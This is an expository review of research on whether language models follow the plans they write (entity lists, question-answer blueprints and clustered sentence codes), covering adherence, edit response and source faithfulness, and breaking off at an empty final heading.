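# Do Language Models Follow the Plans They Write?

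## What it means for a text to follow its plan

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. This procedure does not require the model to decide in advance what a paragraph or chapter will contain, so some systems add an explicit plan, written by the model itself, a person or another program. The plan is a readable or separately stored statement of the coming content, and the model uses it as part of its input when writing the text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) calls this arrangement plan-then-generate. It can help keep long texts coherent, and it lets a person control the content by changing the plan before the text is written, provided that the text follows the plan.

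### Kinds of plan

The most familiar plan is an outline in ordinary language. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model to expand a user's prompt into a description of a whole book, then into plans for chapters and scenes, and finally into prose. Their summaries are bullet points, typically ten to twenty words each, with numerical scores for features such as pacing and dialogue.

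An entity list is a more compact plan that names the people, places, dates and numbers the text will mention, in order. The summarizer in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) writes such a list before each summary. For a two-sentence summary of an article on the film *Frozen*, the list contains "Frozen" and "Disney" for the first sentence, and "Princess Anna", "Kristoff" and "Snow Queen Elsa" for the second. It does not include what Anna does.

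Other plans are embeddings or codes instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A plan embedding represents a sentence or paragraph that the model has yet to write. A plan token, or code, is a symbol from a limited set. In one system that Wyatt and colleagues describe, the developers sorted sentence embeddings into clusters and used the clusters as a set of "writing actions". Such plans can enter the model as extra tokens ahead of the text, or as a vector combined with its computation at every layer. A person can correct an outline by hand, but has to do separate work to find out what a code or an embedding means.

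### Two routes from the input to the text

Call the input *d* (a document to summarize, or a user's request), the plan *c* and the text *s*. Narayan and colleagues describe generation in two stages. The model predicts a plan from the input, with probability p(c|d), and then a text from the plan and the input together, with probability p(s|c,d). The probability of getting a particular plan and a particular text is the product:

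p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) · p(s | c, d)

In their system, a single model writes the entity list and continues straight on to the summary. For training, they extract each list from the human-written summary that follows it. A plan taken from the real target text is called an oracle plan. In use, the model has to predict its own plan, but researchers can still supply an oracle plan to see how well the model writes the summary when the plan is right.

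The second factor includes *d* because the writer can still see the input while writing. Information from the input can therefore reach the text through the plan (d → c → s) or directly (d → s). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes the same two routes for chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before an answer. The prompt can influence the answer through that reasoning or bypass it. Here, bypass means that the model produces the text along the direct route, without depending on the plan. In the extreme case, p(s|c,d) = p(s|d) for every plan *c*, so changing the plan would not change the probability of the text.

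Ordinary training discourages a model from bypassing its plan but does not prevent it. An oracle list tells the model which of many possible summaries comes next, which the document alone cannot determine, so a model that uses the list predicts its training data better. But Narayan and colleagues point out that nothing strictly forces the summary to follow the list, and they only hope that it will. The model also needs to draw on the document directly for some content, since a writer who had the five *Frozen* entities but not the article would have to invent the plot. Bypass is therefore a concern only for content that the plan specifies.

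Designers can also close the direct route by showing the writer only the plan, so that the second stage becomes p(s|c). Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) did this in *Step-by-Step*, a system that turns database facts, such as John's birthplace and employer, into sentences. A rule-based program arranges the facts into ordered trees, which fix the division into sentences and the order of the facts within each. A neural translation model then turns each tree into a sentence without seeing the original facts. With the highest-ranked plans, the output included every planned entity for 98.9% of sentence plans when the facts belonged to categories seen in training, and for 66.7% when they did not. Whenever a sentence included all its planned entities, they appeared in the planned order.

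A writer in this position cannot bypass the plan by drawing on the input, yet its text still left out at least one entity for a third of the plans from unfamiliar categories. Withholding the input removes only one cause of failure. A model may still lack the words for a new kind of fact, and it can still add facts it learned in training. For example, a large model that sees only "Lisbon, 1755" can mention an earthquake from memory.

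### Adherence, edit response and omission

"Following a plan" covers several properties, and an experiment that measures one of them can say little about the others.

Plan adherence is the share of a plan's items that the text carries out, measured without changing the plan. It can be calculated from the plan and the text alone, without access to the model. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents, where the items are steps and a series of actions takes the place of the text. The paper scores the order of the steps separately, since an agent can complete every step in the wrong order.

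Edit response is whether editing the plan changes the text in the way the edit implies and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Measuring it requires generating at least two texts from the same input, one with the original plan and one with the edited plan.

Plan omission is content that the model's internal computation already indicates will appear in the text but that the explicit plan does not state. Researchers look for it in hidden states. A hidden state is the vector, a long list of numbers, that one layer of the model computes at one token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from hidden states alone, such as whether the next paragraph will mention trams. If the probe succeeds on texts outside its training set, the hidden states hold information about that property. Wyatt and colleagues cite *Future Lens*, whose probes could predict words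 two or three tokens ahead from a single hidden state in a model's middle layers.

A model does not necessarily use the information its hidden states contain. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, therefore sets two standards. A hidden state counts as compatible with planning if a probe can recover the coming rhyme word from that position much better than from others. It counts as causally active only if patching it, which means replacing it with the state from a run aimed at a different rhyme, shifts the couplet towards that rhyme. A claim of plan omission also needs a comparison with what a reader could already guess from the plan and the text so far.

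These properties are separate from plan quality, which is whether the plan suits the task. An agent can follow a bad plan exactly. For this reason, *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) scores outlines directly, apart from the text written from them.

Source faithfulness is a separate property, which a text has if the source document supports it. Much of the summarization literature calls this just "faithfulness", which can cause confusion. One summary in Narayan and colleagues follows its plan completely but is not faithful to its source. The plan was a list of entities, "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and the summary said that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. But the player was Luke Leahy, and the article supported neither the first name nor the number in the plan.

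### An outline for a history of Lisbon

Suppose a user asks for a short history of Lisbon, and the model first writes an outline with three items: the earthquake of 1755, the rebuilding of the city, and the trams. The text then describes the earthquake and the rebuilding, skips the trams, and adds a passage on the revolution of 1974. It covers two of the three planned items, so adherence is 67%. The extra passage does not lower the score. Additions need a separate count, because a text that covered all three items would score 100% however much unplanned material it included.

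Some of the 67% may not be due to the outline. The earthquake is probably the best-known event in the city's history, and a model is likely to describe it whether or not the outline mentions it. The request that led the model to put the earthquake in the outline could also lead it to put the earthquake in the text, so the two would agree even under complete bypass. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Breaking the Chain* for checklists and similar structures that a model fills in before a decision, and they edit the structures to get around it.

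A simple correction is to check what the model writes without an outline. The figures below are invented and represent 100 texts in each condition.

| Item | Texts covering it without an outline | Texts covering it with the outline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake of 1755 | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Rebuilding | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Trams | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Average | 65 | 72 | 7 |

Average adherence is 72%, but it would have been 65% without the outline. The outline accounts for seven points, most of which come from the trams.

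*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) measured this kind of difference in image generation, where some models write a passage about the picture before drawing it. In one generator, stating an object's colour in the passage raised the share of images with that colour by 58 percentage points, while stating the number of objects raised the share with that number by only 17. In a separate test, on prompts that the generator already drew correctly without a passage, adding the model's own passage changed the score by −0.07 (standard error 0.07) on a scale from 0 to 2. As in the Lisbon earthquake example, the plan was right and the result agreed with it, but the plan had no measurable effect.

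Replacing an item is a more demanding test. For example, an experimenter might replace the earthquake in the outline with the siege of 1147 and leave the user's request unchanged. If the text follows the outline, it covers the siege and not the earthquake. If it covers the earthquake and not the siege, it has bypassed the plan on this item. If it covers both, the outline can add material but can't keep out material that the request prompts on its own. The size of the response to the edit is the share of texts that include the siege under the edited outline minus the share that include it under the original.

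The rest of the text should stay the same, but in this example, as in real outlines, some items depend on others. Lisbon was rebuilt because of the earthquake, so even a text that follows the edited outline perfectly will mention the earthquake in the passage on the rebuilding. Replacing the trams with the 1998 world exhibition would make a cleaner test, since no other item depends on the trams.

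Any change of wording can also change a model's output, even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that switching the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while merely paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The Lisbon test needs a paraphrase control too, such as an outline that says "the great earthquake of 1755" in place of "the 1755 earthquake". The control matters less for the new item, because a paraphrase is unlikely to introduce a siege. It matters a good deal for the "only there" half of the definition, because the passage on the rebuilding will vary somewhat under any rewording, and only variation beyond that amount counts against the model.

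Some experiments replace the whole plan. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, swapped the model's preliminary plan for one belonging to a different problem. One model's accuracy, by majority vote over 16 attempts, fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. An empty placeholder lowered it only to 94.2%, so the content of the wrong plan caused most of the drop. This shows that the plan affected the model's work, but not that the model carried out the wrong plan, which is what edit response requires.

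### Plans and explanations

Research on explanations calls a related property faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, written reasoning is faithful only if, among other things, its steps affect the conclusion and it omits no decisive cause. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model.

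A plan says what a text will contain before the text exists, which makes it closer to a promise than to an explanation. An explanation is a claim about how an output was produced, so it is false if it doesn't match the process, even if the output is good. If a text doesn't match its plan, the mismatch is a failure of the text rather than the plan.

Faithfulness and adherence also call for different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who could see the model's reasoning would not need an explanation of it. But any reader can check adherence, for example by seeing whether a history of Lisbon covers the trams listed in its plan. A text can adhere fully to a plan that played no part in its production.

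Omissions also matter differently in plans and explanations. An explanation that leaves out a decisive cause is unfaithful, but an outline leaves out nearly everything by design, so a text does not violate its plan by including material the outline omits. The omission becomes a problem when someone treats the outline as a full account of what the model is about to write.

A user who corrects an outline to steer the text needs the outline to affect the text, not just match it. Jia and colleagues observe that no transcript can show whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it; someone has to alter the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Testing whether a text depends on its outline likewise requires altering the outline and seeing what happens to the text.

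## Summaries written from entity lists and question-answer plans

Summarization suits the study of plans because a program can extract a plan from the finished summary in each training example. Google researchers built two influential systems using such plans. FROST (2021) writes a list of entities before the summary, and the question-answer blueprints of 2022 replace the list with questions and their answers. In both, the model still has access to the source document when it writes the summary, so it could bypass the plan.

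### An entity list before the summary

Narayan and colleagues built FROST, their entity-list summarizer, on PEGASUS, an existing summarization model with an encoder that reads the document and a decoder that writes the summary. They kept its architecture and changed only the text it learns to produce. To make the entity lists for training, they used a tagging program to find the names in each human-written summary and simple pattern rules to find the dates and numbers.

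The researchers also trained the model on web pages and news articles before training it on summaries. They removed up to five important sentences from each page or article, and the model had to write the entity list for the missing sentences and then the sentences themselves.

To judge the result, they compared the entities in the model's summary with those in the human-written reference summary. Precision, P, is the share of the model's entities that also appear in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's entities that the model included. Entity F1 combines the two, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

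F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, FROST scored 55.5 and PEGASUS without a plan scored 53.5. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries average about four sentences, FROST scored 53.2 and PEGASUS scored 49.9. Planning the whole summary at once also worked better than writing a separate list before each sentence.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the summaries follow their lists. The researchers discarded each list before scoring, so a low score could come from a poor list or from a summary that ignored a good one.

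### Summaries written from the right list

Oracle lists separate these two causes. When the model receives the list extracted from the reference summary, the list and the reference contain the same entities, and entity F1 becomes a measure of plan adherence. The summary loses points if it leaves out a listed entity or adds an unlisted one. Narayan and colleagues found that FROST then scored 98.6 on XSum and 97.3 on CNN/DailyMail. It kept the order as well. On XSum, a comparison of entities that disregards order gave 98.93, and one that requires the same order gave 98.91. (FROST learns from oracle lists but normally has to use its own, so this test matches its training unusually well.)

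The experiment also measures edit response, since the article stays the same while the list changes. The most telling results come from the roughly 7,800 XSum test articles whose reference summaries contain at least one entity missing from the article. FROST scored 52.1 on these articles with its own lists and 98.7 with oracle lists. It could not have copied the missing entities from the article. It might have known some of them from training, but then it should have produced them more often without the oracle lists, so the oracle lists must have supplied most of them.

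A model can follow a list this closely without having written it. The researchers also trained PEGASUS with the oracle list placed before the article in its input, and it scored 97.9 on XSum and 97.4 on CNN/DailyMail. With the list after the article, it scored 93.6 and 82.4.

Even a perfect entity list leaves much of a summary undetermined. On XSum, oracle lists raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, from 47.8 to only 58.2. Some of the remaining difference comes from synonyms, but an entity list also omits what the entities did.

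A model that closely follows an unsuitable list can produce nonsense. One article reported a warning about the oil industry from Lord Browne, the former head of BP. Given the list "Brent Crude, Unions", FROST attributed the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions". The summary included both entities, but it connected Unions to the story through a made-up job.

### Deleting unsupported entities

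FROST often lists entities that the article does not contain, as in the summary that gave the footballer Luke Leahy the wrong first name. Narayan and colleagues tried to correct this by editing the plan. A program deleted every entity, or part of an entity, that did not occur in the article, and the model wrote a new summary from the edited plan.

They measured the effect with entity precision, the share of entities in the summary that also appear in the article. They also asked three people to rate how faithful each summary was to its article from 1 to 5, using 50 articles from each of two test sets.

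| XSum test articles | Entity precision, original list | Entity precision, edited list | Human rating, original list | Human rating, edited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article contains every entity in the reference summary | 0.751 | 0.943 | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| Article lacks at least one of them | 0.357 | 0.746 | 3.31 | 3.53 |

Entity precision measures how faithful a summary is to its source, but here it also shows how well the edit worked. After the deletions, every entity on the list occurs in the article, so a summary that used only listed entities would score 1. Apart from any errors in matching names, the shortfall comes from entities that the model added without planning them. These made up about 6% of the entities where the article contained everything in the reference, and about 25% where it did not. The edit had a large effect, but the model still included entities that had been deleted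 from the list.

Part of this seems to be learned from the training data, in which many summaries include things that are not in their articles. When the researchers trained only on summaries whose entities all occurred in the article, precision after the deletions rose from 0.746 to 0.826 on the harder set.

The human ratings are less encouraging. The paper reports improvements in human ratings "across the board", but its table shows a slight fall on the easier set, from 4.13 to 4.09. The rise on the harder set was not statistically significant. Combining the deletions with the stricter training data gave the highest rating on the harder set, 3.85, but this was not significantly better than using either method alone. On CNN/DailyMail articles that lacked some of the reference's entities, precision rose from 0.907 to 0.966 while the human rating stayed at 4.63.

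The Walsall example suggests one reason why better entity precision might not make a summary more faithful. Deleting "Liam" and "two" left the list "Walsall, Falkirk, Leahy". In the new summary, Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Leahy "on a free transfer". The summary no longer had the wrong first name or the unsupported number, as the edit implied, but it had a new detail about the terms of the deal. That detail contains no name, date or number, so an entity list could not have included it or ruled it out, and entity precision does not count it.

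The version of FROST trained on the stricter data received the same edited list and wrote that Leahy had joined "for an undisclosed fee". A transfer cannot be both free and for a fee, so at least one of the two summaries was wrong, although both followed the plan completely.

The researchers did not test deleting the same number of entities at random. This control matters little for entity precision, because random deletion would remove supported and unsupported entities alike, and there is no obvious reason why that should raise precision so much. It matters more for the human ratings, because a shorter list may lead to a vaguer summary with fewer details to get wrong.

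### Questions and answers as a plan

An entity list can contain "Ford" without indicating what Ford did. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) made the plan more specific by using question-answer pairs. The blueprint for a short description of the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, includes the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and the answer "Ford". A summary can now fail to follow the plan by leaving the fact out or by contradicting it.

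Existing datasets had no question-answer plans, so the researchers extracted them from the reference summaries. A model wrote a question for each name and noun phrase in a summary. A program then discarded questions that produced a different answer from the one they were written for, split the summary into short claims, and kept at most one question per claim. It gave priority to answers near the end of a claim, where new information usually comes, and removed overlapping pairs. In the Shelby Mustang example, this reduced 18 pairs to four.

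The researchers built three main versions of the system, all from LongT5, a Google model for long inputs. The end-to-end version writes the whole blueprint *b* and then the whole summary *s*, as FROST writes its list and then its summary.

The multitask version writes only the answers, *a*, before the summary, so for an input *d*:

p(a, s | d) = p(a | d) · p(s | a, d)

In a separate run, the model writes questions to match the same answers. A reader therefore sees a complete blueprint, but the model did not use the questions to write the summary.

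The iterative version plans and writes one sentence at a time. It produces the next few pairs and then the next sentence, based on the document and the sentences already written:

p(bᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁ | d, s₁, …, sᵢ)

It does not see the pairs it wrote for earlier sentences.

The multitask and iterative versions were meant to deal with the decoder's output limit of 512 tokens. The researchers tested the system on AQuaMuSe (long answers to search queries), WikiCatSum (opening sections of Wikipedia articles) and SummScreen (recaps of television episodes from their transcripts). A SummScreen recap has an average of 28 question-answer pairs, and the pairs and recap together run to about 598 words, too many to fit within the limit.

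### How much of a blueprint reaches the summary

To measure plan adherence automatically, Narayan and colleagues gave a question-answering model each summary and the questions from its blueprint. They compared the model's answers with the planned ones word by word and called the average match the grounding score. On SummScreen, the iterative version scored 70.8, end-to-end 54.5 and multitask 21.2. On the other two datasets, the end-to-end and iterative versions had similar scores, and multitask scored about 18 to 21 points below the better of the two.

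The question-answering model makes mistakes, so the researchers also ran a human study with 100 examples from each dataset and three raters per example. The raters decided whether the summary mentioned each question-answer pair and, if so, whether it contradicted the pair. They also scored how much information the summary added to the blueprint, from 1 (none) to 3 (a lot).

| Summary | Pairs absent, AQuaMuSe (%) | Pairs absent, WikiCatSum (%) | Pairs absent, SummScreen (%) | Pairs contradicted, SummScreen (%) | Added information, SummScreen |
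|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 6.3 | 2.0 | 26.6 | 5.3 | 1.76 |
| Multitask | 13.2 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 8.7 | 2.60 |
| Iterative | 5.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 1.53 |
| Reference | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.39 |

The reference row shows how much error to expect from the method. The researchers extracted its blueprints from the reference summaries, so no question-answer pair should be missing. The 4.5% marked missing on SummScreen must come from badly generated questions or from the raters' judgements. If we subtract that 4.5%, the iterative version left out between 7% and 8% of its plan.

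The multitask version did worst because raters looked for facts that the model had never planned in full. An answer without its question is little more informative than an entry in an entity list. In a recap of an episode of the crime series *CSI*, the multitask version named "Jackpot's pretzels" as the killer, when Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels was the restaurant where the victim had been eating. The phrase reached the summary, but the model had no question to indicate its role and assigned it the wrong one.

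Lack of space probably explains much of the end-to-end version's failure on SummScreen. The researchers observed that a long blueprint could leave no room for the summary, and the same version left out few question-answer pairs on datasets with shorter plans. An item missing from a SummScreen summary therefore does not mean that the model disregarded it.

The iterative version has only a few pairs to cover in each sentence, and it covers them immediately. This makes the plan easier to follow, but a user cannot read the whole plan before the writing starts. Raters also judged 81.7% of the iterative version's SummScreen pairs redundant, compared with 33.0% for multitask. One sentence can answer several versions of the same question, so this repetition makes the share of absent pairs look better. The reference blueprints were also repetitive, at 95.7%, so comparing the iterative version with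 them is fairer.

The study does not show how much of this agreement depends on the blueprint. A summary written from the same transcript without a plan would also have mentioned some of the planned facts, and the raters did not check such summaries against the blueprints.

### Deleting and rewriting questions

Narayan and colleagues also tested an edit similar to FROST's. They deleted the question-answer pairs whose questions could not be answered from the source and generated the summaries again. A classifier estimated the share of summary sentences that the source supported. For the iterative version, this share rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on AQuaMuSe, from 64.4% to 66.6% on WikiCatSum and from 20.8% to 24.1% on SummScreen. The end-to-end and multitask versions also improved on all three datasets. In most cases, the summaries answered slightly fewer of the questions in the reference blueprints,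 so they lost some useful content.

These gains are in faithfulness to the source. The researchers did not check the summaries for each deleted fact, so some deleted facts may still have appeared. In the human study, the iterative version's SummScreen summaries contained more information from outside their plans after the deletions, with the score rising from 1.53 to 1.89. Either deleted facts that reappeared or other unplanned details could have caused this rise.

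As with FROST, the researchers ran no control that deleted pairs at random. The closest comparison was a variant that limited the iterative version to one question-answer pair per sentence, whether or not the source could answer the question. Its scores for source support were 85.7%, 65.4% and 24.8%, with no statistically significant difference from the scores for deleting unanswerable pairs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from shorter plans, which lead to simpler sentences, and less of it from the choice of which pairs to delete.

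Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Blueprint*, presented a web application in which users can remove questions from a plan or add their own, which gives a closer view of how changing a plan affects the summary. For plans that users write themselves, they trained a model on questions alone, since users may not know the answers.

In one example, a user replaced a question about what Gustave Eiffel had helped to build for the Statue of Liberty with one about how the statue had travelled to New York. The new summary omitted the sentence on Eiffel and described the statue as "later transported to New York City where it was reconstructed". But it also omitted a clause about who had presented the statue to the American ambassador, although the user had not changed the questions about the presentation.

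In another example, a user asked about Cersei Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The user deleted six of the eight original questions and added questions about the actress's awards and fame. The summary gained a sentence on the actress's acclaim and lost the details about the character's family and the books' publication dates. It still named the book series and its author, George R.R. Martin, although the user had deleted the questions about both. These are natural facts to include when introducing the character.

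Both examples resemble FROST's results in that a plan is more effective at adding content than at keeping it out. However, Huot and colleagues chose these examples as demonstrations and left a systematic test of human edits to later work. They also did not compare the unintended changes with those that just rewording the questions would cause.

### Plans with citations and plans for tables

Later work applied blueprints to new tasks, but mostly measured whether the source supports the text. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer a search query from a set of passages and cite those passages. The plan is a list of questions without answers, one for each sentence of the summary. One version of the model writes its own questions. In another, a separate model attaches questions to each passage beforehand, and the summarizer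 copies some of them into its plan.

Human raters found that the cited passages fully supported 46.9% of sentences from a model without a plan, 49.4% with self-written questions and 58.3% with copied questions. The researchers also found that the passages cited in each sentence could answer the corresponding question for 92.3% of self-written questions and 98.0% of copied ones. Neither result establishes that the sentence itself answers the question, because it can cite the right passage but report a different fact from it.

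When the model copies its questions, it doesn't need to write citations, because each question already comes from a known passage. Fierro and colleagues found that this passage supported the corresponding sentence in only 63.8% of cases, whereas written citations supported their sentences in 74.4%. The two figures should be about the same if every sentence answered its question from the question's source passage. The gap is some indirect evidence that certain sentences did not closely follow their questions, although another passage may also have contained the answer.

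*The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation* (Haussmann, 2025) examined more directly how much models rely on the plan. The models had to describe a table of statistics in one sentence, in English or one of several other languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá. Haussmann measured the overlap in short letter sequences between the blueprint and the text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the models with their training data. The last two columns below give an automatic score, trained on human judgements, for how well the source table supports the text.

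| Setting | Overlap in training data | Overlap in model output | Support without blueprints | Support with blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.513 | 0.523 |
| All languages, translated blueprints | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.552 | 0.542 |

Haussmann concludes that the models do not draw on their blueprints enough, and cites this as one reason blueprints did not help in the multilingual setting. The figures fit the general conclusion better than they fit this explanation for the multilingual result. The English model fell much further below its training data than the multilingual model, yet only the English model improved with blueprints. The changes in support were also very small, at 0.01 in each direction. Haussmann's other reason, errors in machine-translating the blueprints, is more convincing because it would explain the low overlap in the multilingual training data.

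Overlap is a rough measure of adherence. For a table on medical care during pregnancy in Kenya, the blueprint paired a question about the rate of care from a skilled provider in 2003 with the correct answer, 88%. The model then wrote: "The proportion of women with antenatal care from a skilled provider in 2003." This repeats much of the question's wording, which raises the overlap, but omits the 88%.

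### Following a false plan

A plan can make a summary more faithful to its source only if the plan is correct. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, using Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and short stories thousands of words long. They trained the model to write question-answer blueprints, lists of the main events, or event lists with questions attached.

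They also trained each kind in two ways. In the end-to-end design, the model writes the plan and then the summary, as in the 2022 system. In the multitask design, the model learns to write plans and summaries as separate tasks and sees no plan when it writes a summary. Any agreement between the two must then come from the story and from what the model learned in training. The multitask design therefore provides the comparison that the 2022 human study lacked.

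Two of the researchers rated summaries of five stories. They counted how many plan points each summary contained (adherence) and how many of its claims the story supported (source faithfulness).

| Kind of plan | Adherence, plan seen (%) | Adherence, plan not seen (%) | Faithfulness, plan seen (%) | Faithfulness, plan not seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 70.0 | 14.0 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
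| Events | 91.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Events with questions | 97.8 | 64.8 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

Summaries written from event lists matched 91.7% of the points in their plans, but summaries written without seeing the plan matched 71.9%. A story's main events, like the earthquake in the Lisbon example, are likely to appear with or without a plan. Summaries written without seeing the blueprint answer its specific questions much less often, so the blueprint probably accounts for most of its 70.0% adherence. The comparison is approximate because the two designs produced different plans and there were only five stories.

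Following the plan did not make the summaries more faithful. The same model scored 75.3% without planning, slightly higher than all three designs that used their plans. Grenander and colleagues found that the plans contained invented material about as often as the summaries did. A summary could therefore follow nearly every point of its plan and repeat the plan's errors, as FROST had done on a small scale with "Liam Leahy".

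The researchers then replaced the model's event lists with better ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, had written from the human reference summaries. The reference summaries supported 98.3% of the points in a manually checked sample of these oracle plans. With the oracle plans, faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 84.6%, and the summaries' coverage of the story's main events rose from 43.2% to 74.2%. Some of the gain in coverage probably came from extra space, because the model's own plans had sometimes been long enough to use up its output limit. Adherence stayed high, at 87.8%.

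Changing the plans therefore changed the summaries, and the plans had caused much of the original problem. But about 15% of the claims in the new summaries were still unsupported, far more than errors in the plans could easily explain. The researchers noticed that the model tended to follow the plan and then add invented material.

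## Sentence plans given as codes or embeddings

A person can read an outline or a list of questions and judge whether the text follows it. When the plan is a code or a vector, a program has to make that judgment by converting the finished text back into the same kind of code or vector and comparing it with the plan. This makes adherence easy to measure over thousands of sentences, but the resulting percentages can be hard to interpret.

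### Writing actions

Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, gave a language model a one-symbol plan for each sentence of a Wikipedia article. They derived the plans from the text of about 285,000 articles, without human labels. They split the articles into sentences, used an existing encoder to turn each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and clustered the embeddings into 1,024 groups. They call the average of each group a writing action, and assign each sentence the action closest to its embedding.

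Nobody chose what the actions would mean, but most of the largest groups are easy to recognize. One contains sentences about where people were born, such as "Shokler was born in Cincinnati on April 27, 1896." Others cover education, careers, populations and the plots of stories. Biographies often go from origin to education to career, so the next action is partly predictable. Some groups, such as one full of Italian people and places, reflect a topic more than a role in the article.

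A separate network, the planner, predicts the next action. It embeds each earlier sentence with the same encoder, combines the embeddings, and assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 actions. Its first choice was correct 24.7% of the time, and it ranked the correct action about 36th on average.

Finally, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 to use the actions. At each token, the model's last layers add a vector computed from the current sentence's action to their calculations. The model still receives the preceding text as input, so it can predict the next token without using the action.

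### Following a plan that is usually wrong

During this last stage of training, each sentence is paired with either an oracle action, which comes from the real sentence and is always right, or a predicted action, which comes from the planner and is wrong about three times in four. Cornille and colleagues trained one model on each kind and tested both with predicted actions, because when a model writes new text there is no real next sentence from which to derive an oracle action.

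Adherence, the share of generated sentences that fell in the planned cluster, was about 40% after training on oracle actions and 20% after training on predicted ones.

The ranking reverses for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token of real text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 25 is equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The researchers also trained a model that always received the same uninformative action, to separate the value of the plans from the value of extra training on Wikipedia. They repeated the experiment with OLMo 1B, a larger model.

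| Actions in training | Actions in testing | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | Same action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| Oracle | Predicted | 26.94 | 11.99 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Oracle | Oracle | 23.92 | 10.99 |

The model that followed its plans twice as often was worse at predicting real text, and even slightly worse than the model with no useful plan. To see why, let *h* be the preceding text, *a* the action of the real next sentence, and *â* the planner's prediction. The best possible prediction of the next sentence *s* is then:

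p(s | h, â) = Σₐ p(a | h, â) · p(s | h, a)

The sum covers every action the next sentence might actually have, weighting each by its probability given the planner's prediction. When the model is trained on oracle actions, the stated action is always correct, so the model learns to give it all the weight. Predicted actions are correct only a quarter of the time, so a model trained on them learns to discount the plan, giving the stated action about a quarter of the weight on average and spreading the rest over other actions.

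The model trained on oracle actions never learns that the planner can be wrong. When the planner predicts a sentence about education but the article turns to a person's career, the model gives too little probability to the words that actually appear.

Following a plan closely has advantages when the model writes its own text, because it doesn't have to predict a real next sentence. Cornille and colleagues used a simple statistical model of real articles to measure how typical the order of actions was in generated ones. GPT-2 scored 91.6 after training on oracle actions, 205.9 after training on predicted ones and 352.8 with the uninformative action, where lower is again better. But this score uses the same clusters as the plans, which favors any model that follows typical plans closely. MAUVE, which compares generated and real text more generally on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the two planning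 versions of GPT-2 almost equal scores, 0.45 and 0.44. For OLMo, the version trained on predicted actions did better, with 0.56 against 0.43.

### Adherence without a plan

If sentences fell into clusters at random, about one in 1,024, or 0.1%, would match the plan. Both models match the plan far more often than this, but so would any sensible continuation of the article. As in the Lisbon example, a fair comparison requires text written without the plan. Cornille and colleagues could have used their model with the uninformative action for this, but they did not report how often its sentences matched the planner's predictions.

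The planner's accuracy gives a rough substitute. Real Wikipedia sentences fell in the predicted cluster 24.7% of the time, and the people who wrote them had never seen the prediction. A model that ignored the plan entirely but imitated Wikipedia perfectly would therefore score 24.7% on the same articles. The 20% adherence rate is below this, so it is no evidence that the model followed its plans. (GPT-2 imitates Wikipedia imperfectly, and the planner may be more or less accurate on generated text, so the true rate without a plan could be somewhat different.)

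The perplexity results are better evidence that this model used its actions at all, since its perplexity was 1.14 lower than with the uninformative action. The 40% rate, however, is high enough to suggest that the model trained on oracle actions often followed the plan to write what it would not have written otherwise.

The measure is also strict. With 1,024 clusters, some neighbouring clusters must be very similar, yet a sentence that falls just outside the intended cluster counts as a complete failure. Nobody knows what score a model would get if it followed every action as closely as possible.

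### Trying all 1,024 actions

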